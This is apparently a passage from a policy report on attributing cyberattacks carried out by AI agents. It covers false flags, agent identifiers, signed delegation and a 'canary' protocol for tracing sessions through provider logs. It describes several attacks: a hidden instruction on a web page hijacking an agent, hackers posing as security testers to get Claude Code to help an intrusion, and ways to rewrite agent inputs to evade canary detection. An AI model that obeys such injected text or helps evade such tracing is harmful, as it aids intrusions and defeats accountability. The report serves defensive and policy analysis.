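Because the result is a matter of degree, intelligence services have standard ways of stating it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, asks analysts to distinguish how likely a judgement is to be true from their confidence, which depends on the quality and quantity of the sources, the reasoning and the analysts' understanding of the subject. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) assigns a range of probabilities to each term for likelihood and forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. The UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* draws a similar distinction, with slightly different terms and ranges.

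| US term | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

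People often confuse confidence with likelihood. A critical paper from about 2019, released by the National Intelligence University (2024), found that US agencies defined confidence levels differently and that most products seemed to default to "moderate". One of its examples uses two imaginary countries, Sylvania and Freedonia. An analyst can sensibly judge with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow. But it makes no sense to judge with low confidence that Sylvania will almost certainly invade, because poor evidence can't support near-certainty.

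Agencies can also agree on a conclusion but differ over how well the evidence supports it. In 2017 the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) all judged that Russia had tried to help Donald Trump's election chances. The CIA and FBI had high confidence in this judgement and the NSA had moderate confidence, according to the assessment reproduced in OODA Loop's *Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections*.

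Security companies have adopted the same vocabulary. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* uses ODNI's scale with minor changes to suit the company's way of working. So "high confidence" from a company may not mean exactly what it means from a government, and the public usually has less chance to find out what the company's judgement was based on.

Confidence in a new judgement can also depend on earlier ones. According to guidance released by ODNI (2018), some judgements rest directly on collected information and others on earlier judgements. Anthropic's attribution of the Claude Code campaign to China seems to rest partly on earlier judgements, since it relied on resemblances to groups that analysts had already attributed to China. If an earlier attribution was wrong, the error carries over to the new one.

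### Models without a cooperative provider

The main argument against relying on these methods is that an attacker can avoid the provider by downloading an open-weight model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at agent work and cost roughly half as much to run. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 for its own investigation and liked that no attack data left its machines. An attacker who runs the model gets the same privacy, because no AI company has account records, payments or prompts, and any stored prompts are on the attacker's own computers.

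Even when a provider exists, it may not help. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, but the hacker in Unit 42's case used DeepSeek's own hosted service, so the company presumably had logs. Lee argues that attacks using Chinese models are harder to trace and stop because the models' developers don't report criminal use. Unit 42's report fits this, since it includes what OpenAI confirmed about the hacker's requests and account but mentions no similar help from DeepSeek. American companies aren't fully open either, as the Medicare case showed, but they publish reports on misuse and sometimes answer investigators' questions. If a hacker works for the Chinese state and uses a Chinese provider, the victim's government would have to ask the country it suspects for help.

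This is already a practical problem. TeamT5, a Taiwanese threat-intelligence company, found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and malware development. According to NDTV, one group, Grimfengxi, used DeepSeek to write attack code. Huapi attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek. Teleboyi used DeepSeek to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, said hackers liked DeepSeek because it was relatively powerful and had weak safeguards. Hackers also used non-Chinese models. A group that TeamT5 calls Slime22 posed as an engineer running security tests to persuade Claude Code to help it move through a Taiwanese technology company's systems.

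The doubling is hard to interpret because the published account gives neither the number of attacks nor the period of comparison, and the groups might have become busier for other reasons. For attribution, it matters more that TeamT5 could name the groups, even though it couldn't always tell which model they had used and doesn't appear to have had help from DeepSeek. It had the hackers' own scripts and logs, and years of experience with Chinese groups. Investigators can therefore continue without the provider's records, but their work is harder, and they have to rely on older kinds of evidence, including the coding habits that agents are making less distinctive.

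### Hijacked agents

A hijacked agent causes a different problem, because all the records can be genuine and still lead to an innocent operator. An attacker might steal an API key and run agents on someone else's account, so the provider's logs identify the victim as the customer. Cybersecurity Dive reports that hackers are targeting AI systems to steal credentials and take over victims' cloud environments. An attacker can also give new instructions to an agent running on its owner's machine through a web page, an email or tampered software. Google has described a criminal group that compromised AI software and tried to move from there into victims' wider networks.

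Suppose the freight broker's agent reads a page of shipping prices that contains a hidden instruction to break into the port's database. The server, the account and the payment details would all correctly identify the broker. Only the content of the session would show that the instruction came from outside. An investigator could find it if the provider or the broker had kept everything the agent read, but not from a log of times and account numbers.

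Investigators are used to hijacked computers, like Karen's in Lin's example, but those usually contain malware that they can find. The only sign that an agent was hijacked may be a paragraph of text it read earlier. A guilty broker could also plant the hidden text and send the agent to read it, so that the agent appears to have been hijacked. Edwards (2017), writing well before AI agents of this kind existed, pointed out that attackers can disguise attacks as accidents or incompetence.

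### False flags and the 2018 Winter Olympics

A false flag is evidence planted to make investigators blame the wrong party. The best-documented case in hacking is Olympic Destroyer, the malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It took the Games' website offline, so people couldn't print their tickets, and cut off the wifi for reporters at the ceremony.

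CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* recounts that within days of the attack, researchers had found features that pointed to China, Russia and North Korea. Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, found that the malware wiped large files in a way that matched a tool of Lazarus, a North Korean group, but descriptions of that tool were public and anyone could have copied it. About 18.5 per cent of the code matched a password-stealing tool of APT3, a Chinese group, but that tool borrowed from Mimikatz, a program anyone can download. One function for generating encryption keys had previously appeared only in the malware of another Chinese group, APT10. The malware also spread through networks in much the same way as NotPetya, a destructive attack of 2017. Talos concluded that the evidence was contradictory and that software alone could not show who was responsible.

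Kaspersky found the most convincing clue, then discovered it was fake. Microsoft's programming tools write a hidden record, called the Rich header, into each program they build, listing the tools used. Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, reported that the header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component was identical to one in Lazarus malware. Taken at face value, this meant that the same people had built both programs on the same system. But the header listed tools from Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's software, while the program's start-up code came from Visual Studio 2010 and the program referred to a file that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out. The attackers had copied the header from a Lazarus program.

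Kaspersky also found a version of the malware apparently built in a hurry, about an hour and forty minutes after the attack on the Pyeongchang hotels. Its header looked genuine, probably because the attackers had forgotten to fake it. The attackers had expected someone to use this type of evidence for attribution, although Vitaly Kamluk of Kaspersky told SecurityWeek that, as far as the company knew, nobody had done so before.

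In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over Olympic Destroyer, NotPetya and other attacks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) accuses two of the officers of developing parts of both programs. If that is right, the resemblance to NotPetya that Talos noticed in February 2018 was a true clue, but nobody at the time could have distinguished it with certainty from the false ones. The charges took more than two and a half years to bring, with help from several foreign governments, technology companies and the UK's intelligence services. A criminal charge is not proof, but the prosecutors evidently had much more evidence than the code.

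A false flag can succeed even if no intelligence service believes it. The Cipher Brief argues that the aim may be to make the public doubt the attribution, which weakens political support for a response. Talos made the related point that a state can cite researchers' mistaken conclusions when it denies an attack.

### How much planted evidence matters

An example with invented numbers shows how the possibility of planting affects a conclusion. Suppose investigators find Russian comments in an agent's code, as Google did with "exploit_agent", and start with even odds that the author speaks Russian. If Russian-speaking authors leave such comments 80% of the time and other authors 5% of the time, the comments are 16 times as likely if the author speaks Russian. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by that ratio, giving odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%.

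Suppose some of the other authors plant Russian comments on purpose, so that the 5% becomes 40%. The comments are then only twice as likely if the author speaks Russian, and the probability falls to 67%. The code is the same, but the investigators' conclusion drops from "very likely" to "likely" in ODNI's terms. Investigators who can't tell which rate is right, and give the two equal weight, should use the average, 22.5%, which gives a probability of 78%. Near-certainty and low confidence don't go together, because serious doubt about the evidence should already have lowered the probability.

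For the rate to reach 40%, about 37% of the other authors would have to plant comments, which seems high for the period when people wrote malware by hand. Whoever forged the Rich header needed expert knowledge, but someone using a coding agent can just ask it to write the comments in Russian.

More clues of the same kind may not help. Suppose the author also seems to work Moscow office hours, as 80% of Russian speakers would and 5% of other authors who aren't faking anything. If the forgers always fake both clues, the second one slightly lowers the probability that the author speaks Russian, from 67% to 63%, because a forger is more likely than a real Russian speaker to show both. By contrast, a clue that forgers could not fake would raise the probability from 67% to 91%, even if Russian speakers were only five times as likely as other authors to show it. Showing that the author worked for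 Russia would take separate evidence.

The most useful evidence is therefore whatever the attacker couldn't easily reach or didn't know about. Intercepted conversations between the people who ordered an operation are one example, although outsiders usually have to take a government's word for them. Material that only one group possesses also helps, such as the private source code shared by Stuxnet and Duqu, or the stolen credentials that matched in the Hugging Face case. Records that somebody else made before the attack, particularly payment histories and years of ordinary online activity, are harder to forge than comments in a file. An attacker can still steal an account with a long history, so investigators also need to check that its owner controlled it at the time.

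Forgers can also make mistakes, as the makers of the Olympic Destroyer malware did. An agent that takes thousands of actions gives investigators more places to look for a contradiction. How much this will help is unclear, since forgers can use AI to check their work for inconsistencies.

When an agent was hijacked or caused harm by accident, the best evidence is the complete session record, including the operator's original instructions and everything the agent read afterwards. Usually only the provider or the operator has this record. Investigators need to know which provider or operator to ask, but agents are not currently required to carry anything that would identify either one.

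## The case for making agents identifiable

Investigators can trace a single agent with enough time and help from other companies. The argument for making agents identifiable in advance is that there will soon be too many incidents to investigate this way. Chocron and colleagues compare the problem with software vulnerabilities, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) analyses and catalogues. Submissions of new vulnerabilities rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST processed nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but its backlog still grew and it had to start prioritising them by risk.

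The comparison is loose, because most victims of a minor intrusion never need to know who was behind it. But tracing an agent can require records from several companies and perhaps a foreign court, so it would probably take far fewer cases to overwhelm investigators than it took to overwhelm NIST's analysts. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the law and economics of delegation. People normally control agents through incentives, monitoring and enforcement, and all three may fail when the agent is software acting at superhuman speed and scale. Kolt argues that new technical and legal infrastructure is needed, partly to make AI agents visible.

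Engineers have proposed giving each agent an identifier, having operators sign the permissions they give their agents, and planting signals that a provider can later find in its logs.

### Identifiers

The idea of an agent identifier comes largely from *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). The paper compares it to an aircraft's tail number, which distinguishes one Boeing 747 from another and can be used to look up its maintenance history. It proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, roughly one user's session with it, because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently, for example if someone has hijacked one of them.

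An ID consists of an identifier and some attributes. The identifier could be a code for the system followed by a code for the instance. For the attributes, Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest the system's documentation, a database of past incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or that it created.

The provider would issue the ID, and the agent would send it with every request to an outside service. The ID need not include the operator's name, because the provider can keep the link to a customer account in its own records. In the port example, the hosting firm in Singapore would issue the ID. If the port's system recorded the ID, Kenya would know which firm to contact and which session to ask about, but it would still have to ask the firm who the customer was.

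A service can rely on an ID only if nobody altered it on the way, it came from the claimed issuer, it belongs to the agent presenting it, and the issuer is trustworthy. Existing technology could meet most of these conditions. Encrypted connections prevent tampering, digital signatures prove who issued the ID, and a content-provenance standard called C2PA could tie an ID to a particular output. Chan and colleagues leave the question of whether to trust the issuer for later work. They also point out that a genuine ID can contain wrong information. For example, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's published documentation.

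In one scenario from Chan and colleagues, a scammer's agent creates several sub-agents, possibly with different providers, and has them call people. The phone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the call record. When victims complain, police take the IDs to the providers, with a warrant if necessary, and follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that police might manage this anyway by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs would mainly save time, which still matters if the concern is the number of cases. But the links are easy to break, since a user can copy the contents of one session into a new one by hand.

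Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, mostly where agents move money or contact people, and they think services should still admit agents that have no ID.

### Signed delegation and registries

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, want an agent to be able to prove who sent it and what that person allowed it to do. They build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another, or let a calendar app read their flight bookings. Their scheme has four steps:

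1. The operator logs in to an identity service, which issues a signed token with information about the operator.
2. The operator registers the agent with the same service, and the agent gets a token of its own. This contains a unique identifier and perhaps a description of the agent's abilities and limits. The company that supplies the agent could do the registration automatically.
3. The operator signs a delegation token. It contains references to the other two tokens, such as cryptographic fingerprints, so nobody can substitute a different operator or agent. It also states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a service can check whether the operator has withdrawn it.
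4. The service that the agent wants to use checks the tokens before letting it in.

Agents also pass work to other agents. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of OpenID Connect, requires a service to check the whole chain of delegation and forbids agents from passing on more permissions than they have. It also advises against shared secrets such as passwords for agents, because automated systems are more likely to leak them.

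The freight broker could sign a token that allows its agent to read price pages at certain ports and nothing else. South and colleagues consider plain-language instructions too unreliable to enforce such a limit. They would have a language model translate the instructions into a precise list of permitted resources, which the operator then approves.

The token would not have stopped the break-in, because an agent that guesses an administrator's password gets in as the administrator, and the port's system would not require the token. It could still have provided evidence. If the agent had shown its token when it first fetched the public prices, the port would have received the broker's signed name from the same source as the attack, shortly before it happened. A permission limited to public prices would also suggest that the broker hadn't ordered a break-in, though a dishonest broker could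 sign the same permission.

The operator's identity in such a token may be no more than an email account. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that current protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. It proposes an independent registry that ties each agent to one or more identified legal persons, with machine-readable legal rules that a system checks whenever the agent acts. It also recommends that organisations admit only registered agents. Such a registry would help a government investigating an incident much more than an email address would, because it would lead to a company or person, and usually to a country.

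Standards for identifying AI agents are at an early stage. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's basic technical standards, developed OAuth and is working on ways to identify programs that run across several services, but neither effort started with AI agents in mind. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked on NIST's behalf, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, how existing standards could be applied to agents. They received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a notice for an Identiverse conference session.

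NIST is planning a demonstration project, but Booth and colleagues limit it to agents that companies use within their own systems. It will not initially cover "external agents from untrusted sources", so it excludes all the agents in the incidents of 2025 and 2026, which reached their victims from outside.

NIST has since published more guidance. In August, it warned that many identity problems in agent systems have troubled identity management for decades. In September, it finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series on agent identity, followed on 27 October. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments.

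PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the US government also lacked a unified system for establishing an agent's identity across its agencies, according to Doug Cossa, the intelligence agencies' chief information officer, who spoke in August. His office planned to begin pilots in the autumn. In March, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, told NIST that the identity systems implemented for agents fell short of what people expect.

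### The canary protocol

Chocron and colleagues propose a method that needs no cooperation from the operator. An agent that runs on a hosted model has to send much of what it reads to the model's provider. If someone gets the agent to read something distinctive, the provider can search its logs for that content.

The victim reports the incident to an authority, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, which has an authenticated relationship with the providers. The protocol then works as follows:

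1. The authority secretly picks one or more canaries and puts them where the agent will read them. If the agent answers messages, the authority can simply write to it. Otherwise it has to predict where the agent will go next and place the canaries there in advance, for example in a file that triggers an alert when something opens it.
2. The authority records when the agent read the canaries and sends them, with a short time window, to each participating provider.
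3. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in that window and counts how many of the canaries each one contains.
4. The provider ranks the sessions that contain enough of them. It can then warn or suspend the account, or give the authority the results for further investigation. The authority sees nothing from unrelated sessions.

A lexical canary is an exact string, such as an invented reference code in a support message. It works well if the operator isn't trying to hide, but an operator who wants to hide can use a program to rewrite everything the agent reads before the provider sees it. A semantic canary is a property of the content that survives rewriting, such as a caller's anger or the purpose of a web page. Many sessions involve angry callers, so the authority uses a combination of properties. If it secretly picks 5 from a list of 30, there are 142,506 possible combinations.

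The provider reports a match if it finds at least *m* of the *k* chosen properties. Suppose the authority picks 5 and the provider requires 3. An evader who knows the full list of 30 properties but not which 5 were picked has to remove at least 3 of those 5 (*k* − *m* + 1). If the evader always removes the same 10 properties from everything the agent reads, the formula in the paper gives a 19% chance of escaping. The chance rises to 50% for 15 properties and 81% for 20, and escape is certain only if the evader removes 28. The authority also picks properties that the agent needs for its task, so a scam agent that can no longer tell whether its victim is angry should be worse at scamming.

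### How well canaries worked in tests

Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol on three kinds of agent. For communication agents, they generated 200,000 conversations with a small language model and had another model rewrite some of the human messages to add the canaries. For web agents, they marked 10,000 real web pages and used about 200,000 unmarked pages to measure false matches. For hacking agents, they built an agent on a small open model and tested it on 15 custom hacking exercises, where it succeeded 46% of the time without interference.

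Lexical canaries worked almost perfectly when they reached the model. The search found every reference code in a conversation and every random identifier in the hacking exercises. Some canaries on web pages never reached the model, because agents often strip or summarise a page before the model reads it. Visible text survived this processing better than hidden data.

The results for semantic canaries were more mixed. The table shows how often the provider found marked sessions when the authority used five canaries. In the rephrasing test, the evader rewrote everything without knowing the list of possible canaries. In the targeted test, the evader knew the list and rewrote every listed property it found.

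| Agent | Canaries required for a match | Found, no evasion | Found, after rephrasing | Found, after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Communication | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The biggest weakness is false matches. If 10,000 unrelated conversations were active in the window, a 1.5% false-match rate would wrongly match 150 of them. The authority can reduce false matches by using more canaries and a stricter threshold. With nine canaries and a threshold of six, the provider found 79.0% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 0.20% of the others. That rate would still match 20 innocent sessions in 10,000, or 2,000 in a million, and Chocron and colleagues expect providers to have millions of sessions running at once.

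An authority that can reach the agent twice, with a new secret choice each time, could greatly reduce false matches. If false matches in the two rounds were independent, only about 4 sessions in a million would match both times, though the provider would find the right session only about 62% of the time. The rounds probably wouldn't be fully independent, because some conversations naturally contain many of the properties. A semantic match is therefore better treated as a lead than as proof, which is roughly how Chocron and colleagues present it.

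Evasion hurt the evader's own results. With nine canaries in each conversation, targeted rewriting reduced the share of marked conversations found from 100% to 84.7%, but it also roughly doubled the length of the messages and lost 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers. In separate runs with six canaries, the hacking agent's success rate fell from 39% to 17% when the evader rewrote what the agent read. An evader can also drop every session that contains a suspicious number of listed properties. But ordinary sessions contain them too, so at the strict settings this meant discarding 84.0% of unmarked conversations, 45.9% of web pages and 42.7% of hacking sessions. A scammer who depends on volume could hardly accept such losses, though a spy with a single target and plenty of time might put up with a slower or clumsier agent.

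The tests were fairly small and artificial. The false-match rate for hacking agents comes from only 150 unmarked sessions, so one misclassified session changes it by about 0.7 percentage points. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the marked ones easier to detect.

Searching for exact strings looks practical. In a test with between 2,000 and 13,000 sessions, search time grew in proportion to the number of sessions, and searching the model's own tokens (the units into which it splits text) was about twice as fast as searching ordinary text. A provider has to search only the sessions in the time window, not its whole archive. Semantic canaries take more work, since the provider has to run a classifier on each session in the window. The authority also has to act quickly, because the provider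 would keep the data needed for semantic canaries only for a short time.

### What canaries would have changed at Hugging Face

Hugging Face could have used the protocol without planting anything. Under Chocron and colleagues' definition, any string the agent read can serve as a lexical canary if it is long enough and unique within the time window. The credentials the agents stole met this definition, and Hugging Face had a list of them and a timeline of events within hours of starting its analysis. After replacing the credentials, it could safely have sent one to each provider and asked each to search for it.

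OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials in its own files on 20 July, a week after the compromise ended. With such an arrangement, OpenAI might have found them five or six days earlier, before Hugging Face told the public about an unknown attacker.

This assumes that the credentials passed through the model. An agent can write a script that copies a key from one file to another without the model ever reading it. If that happened, a file name or an error message might have been a better search term. It also assumes that OpenAI would have searched its internal research systems as well as its customers' accounts. And Hugging Face didn't know whether the attacker was using a hosted model, so it would have had to ask every major provider.

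The protocol would not have helped Hugging Face detect the intrusion over the weekend. Decoy files with alerts attached might have, but companies can already use those without involving AI providers. A match also would not have shown whether anyone had ordered the attack, because establishing that depended on OpenAI's records of the test. The protocol would not have helped in the Medicare case, because it starts only after a victim notices something.

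Identifiers might have helped in a different way. If the outside storage service where the agents kept their material had required an ID from every agent, its records would have pointed to OpenAI.

### Objections to identification

Chan and colleagues respond to the objection that an operator who means harm won't give an agent an honest ID. They argue that services such as phone companies and trading platforms could refuse agents without IDs or limit how much they can do. Similarly, HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, became normal partly because browsers warned people about sites that lacked it.

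This is a good reply for fraud, where the agent needs a bank or a phone line. It is only a partial reply for break-ins, because an intruder doesn't ask the victim for permission, though it still needs servers, storage and messaging accounts. A service would also have to recognise an agent that pretends to be a person. The usual tests for telling people from software are getting less reliable, so services might end up requiring everyone to prove that they are human. Operators can also lend each other IDs. Or one operator can use an ID to obtain something for another, which Chan and colleagues compare to buying alcohol for minors.

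Operators who run an open-weight model on their own machines avoid the provider's search. Chocron and colleagues reply that the strongest models are hosted and that criminals use them for the same reasons as everyone else. Their examples are the Claude Code campaign and a lone operator who used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. The protocol also covers hosted copies of open-weight models, because the hosting company has logs. This argument has weakened as open-weight models have come close to the hosted ones at agent work. A careful state hacking group can now probably do without a provider, but the freight broker has no reason to, so the protocol is likely to work better for accidents than for espionage.

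Chan and colleagues suggest that people who run their own models could get IDs from an automated service like Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates to websites. But Let's Encrypt checks only that the applicant controls the web address, and an equivalent for agents would do little to identify the operator.

Stolen credentials could be worse than none, because investigators may trust a signed credential more than an internet address. Chan and colleagues warn that this could lead to false accusations against people without the means to defend themselves, and they think an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation. Short expiry times and quick withdrawal, as in South and colleagues' scheme, limit how long a thief can use a token. They don't help if an attacker hijacks the agent itself, because its credentials are still genuine.

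Canaries can also implicate the wrong operator. An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately could forward a marked page to somebody else's hosted agent, perhaps in an email. If that agent reads the page within the time window, the provider's search will find the innocent operator and miss the attacker. The attacker would not need to know which part of the page was the canary. The provider should read the whole session before it suspends anyone or gives out a name, because the session would probably show that the agent had only opened an email.

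Privacy is a bigger problem for identifiers than for canaries. Chan and colleagues worry that services could use IDs to track an agent across the internet, much as cookies track people, and learn a great deal about its user. Hackers could steal a provider's list of which customer has which ID, and an overreaching government could demand it. Someone who uses an agent to criticize a government anonymously would have good reason to fear these risks.

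One way to protect privacy is to have agents reveal less. South and colleagues point to verifiable credentials, a standard that lets an agent prove one fact, such as that its operator is a registered company, without disclosing the rest. Services could also require IDs only for risky activities such as large payments. Canaries don't require operators to identify themselves in advance, and ordinary users would never notice them. But a government could abuse them by putting canaries on a dissident forum and asking a provider whose agents had read them. Chocron and colleagues want providers to accept only authorised requests with a legitimate basis, limit the number of requests and keep records for audit. Those safeguards depend on the provider being willing and able to refuse its own government.

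A provider may also refuse a foreign request. Kenya could ask the firm in Singapore to search its logs, but the protocol does not require the firm to answer, and Chocron and colleagues assume that the provider is honest. If the provider is in the state that Kenya suspects, Kenya could put very little trust in a reply that nothing matched.

Signed credentials have an advantage here because the port can check and store one when the agent arrives, before any dispute. Verifiable credentials don't always need a central identity service to confirm them, so a foreign company couldn't block the check later. But Kenya would still have to trust the issuer, and a state that wanted to protect its hackers could give them valid credentials in invented names, as intelligence services have long done with passports. Kenya could stop accepting credentials from that issuer, but that would also shut out the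 honest operators who use it.

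## The view that a state answers for any agent it deploys

Many international lawyers think attribution is largely settled once investigators show that a state's own forces or one of its agencies deployed the agent. They hold that the state then answers for whatever the agent does, including things nobody ordered, and that the Articles on State Responsibility already lead to this result.

### Organs, delegated powers and adopted conduct

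Under Article 4, the conduct of a state organ counts as the conduct of the state. Organs of any rank qualify, including the armed forces, ministries, courts, police, and provincial and city bodies. If a Chilean city council had deployed the agent that broke into the Kenyan port, Kenya would need to show that the council was an organ and was acting as one, but not that anyone senior in the government knew.

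Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but hold some governmental authority under the state's law, when they are using that authority. The Commission's commentary mentions private security firms that act as prison guards and airlines that carry out immigration checks. If a Chilean statute let a private company seek out and disable hostile computers, Chile would answer for the company's agent when the agent did that work, but Article 5 would not apply when the company used the same agent to compare freight prices. An ordinary contract to supply the government with software would not bring the company under Article 5 either.

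Under the International Law Commission's Article 7, an organ's conduct remains an act of the state "even if it exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions", as long as the organ acts in its official capacity. The same rule applies to the bodies in Article 5. The commentary discusses the Caire case, in which two Mexican officers shot a French citizen after failing to extort money from him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible in 1929 because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used means that the army had given them.

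Article 11 makes a state responsible for conduct that was not its own when it happened if the state later acknowledges and adopts the conduct as its own. After Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice held that the occupation became an act of the Iranian state once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities had approved it and decided to prolong it. According to the commentary, mere support or endorsement is not enough.

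This rule could matter for accidents, because nobody needs to have ordered the intrusion in the first place. If a company found that its agent had got into a foreign ministry's network, and its government told it to keep the access open and hand over the files, the government would have gone a long way towards adopting the intrusion. (From then on, Article 8, which covers private parties acting on a state's instructions, would probably apply as well.)

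### Using the agent as the act of the state

Lawyers developed this view mainly for autonomous weapons, such as drones that search for their own targets. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, find it odd that the debates about those weapons and about cyber operations stayed separate for so long. Stuxnet needed a person's help to get into the Iranian plant but no instructions once inside. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law* finds that autonomy raises no new core legal issues in cyberspace, though it makes breaches more likely because the effects are harder to predict.

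*Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (Gaeta, 2024) considers a weapon that uses machine learning to pick targets, malfunctions, and hits something its user did not intend. Gaeta argues that the act of the state is the attack itself, which members of its armed forces carry out by using the weapon. Article 4 therefore covers the attack whatever weapon they choose, even one whose software selects the target.

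The argument depends on the claim that attribution does not require an official's decision to have caused the harm. Gaeta says that the Commission rejected such a requirement. Roberto Ago, whose reports shaped the attribution rules, wrote that attribution has "nothing to do with a link of natural causality". The law designates certain people whose conduct counts as the state's when they are performing a state function, so nobody has to trace a causal chain from their decision to the particular target.

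Causation can still matter in proving the breach. If a rule prohibits causing damage, the injured state has to show that the agent caused the damage.

Gaeta also worries about letting states disown an attack because opaque software produced it. Outsiders already struggle to investigate military operations because states disclose so little about them. Allowing this defence would make investigation even harder and give states a reason to prefer opaque software.

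### Development and purchase

Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, reaches nearly the same conclusion by a different route. She starts from the commentary's requirement of human conduct and infers that this conduct must have caused or contributed to the breach. Whose conduct matters then depends on how the system works:

- An operator may really control the system, as when a soldier uses image recognition as an aid to what the soldier can already see. The operator's conduct is then enough.
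- A system may run by itself once somebody activates it, as some air defences do. The operator has little time to abort an attack, so the relevant conduct is the decision to deploy the system and set its limits.
- A system may recommend targets for a person to approve. If the recommendations come too fast for the person to assess them properly, the relevant conduct is again the decision to adopt the system.
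- A future system might be so independent that its link to any human conduct was too weak. One could then treat the system itself as acting under the state's direction or control.

Today's hacking agents mostly resemble the air defences, because a person sets a goal and some limits, then leaves the agent to work. Boutin dislikes her own solution for the future system, because it implies that software can be an independent agent with some sort of subjectivity. She still concludes that there is no responsibility gap for states.

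Gaeta objects that if deciding to deploy an air defence system is a sufficient cause, it is hard to see why deciding to deploy a more independent system would not be. And if causation is that broad, requiring it adds nothing once an official has used the system. This objection seems sound, but Boutin's approach has the separate advantage of drawing attention to decisions made long before the harm.

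A wrongful act need not cause damage, so a state can commit one while building or buying a system if it breaches an obligation that applies at that stage. For example, Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful. Boutin argues that states must design AI systems to comply with their obligations, test what they buy and seek information from suppliers. Secrecy and technical complexity do not excuse a state from these duties. If a system cannot comply, the state must stop developing it or give people a larger role in operating it.

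This duty has had little visible effect on cyber agents. According to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, no state has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon under Article 36. The United States has not ratified the protocol, and an agent built for peacetime spying may not count as a weapon or method of warfare.

### Persons, machines and Jaemin Lee's objection

The Articles refer to organs, persons, groups and entities, but not to machines. Rohit Gupta argues in *Who Let the Bots Out* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that all these words identify the human beings behind the conduct. A state's law can determine which bodies are its organs, but on this reading it could not make software an organ. Gupta thinks Article 7 doesn't help either, because it would apply to the commander who approved the system, not to the system itself.

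Gaeta agrees with this reading of Article 7 and criticises Boutin for suggesting that the article could cover an AI system. The textual objection therefore works against theories that treat the agent itself as an organ, but it is much weaker against Gaeta's own view, which requires a human being only to deploy the agent.

International law has also dealt with devices that strike without anyone choosing the target. Under a 1907 Hague convention, a neutral state that lays mines off its coast has to give notice, and the Commission's commentary mentions a state that fails to do so as one that would be responsible. The comparison with AI agents is imperfect, since a mine doesn't seek out further targets as an agent might, but it suggests that the state's act can consist of deploying the device.

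According to Gupta, Jaemin Lee makes a more ambitious objection, that state responsibility for AI will depend on how AI develops. Lee argues that autonomous systems may eventually move so far beyond human control that they need legal personality, and that it would then be problematic to blame a creator or owner who neither knew of nor controlled what the system did. As a possible solution, Lee suggests reading "organ" or "entity" to include an AI system to which a state has delegated authority.

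Article 4 has never required a state to know about or control the particular act. Mexico was responsible for what its two officers did to Caire whether or not it knew about it. Giving AI agents legal personality would not obviously change much, because soldiers are legal persons and states answer for them. Excusing a state when its agent acts on its own still has some intuitive appeal, since people don't usually blame parents for the crimes of their adult children.

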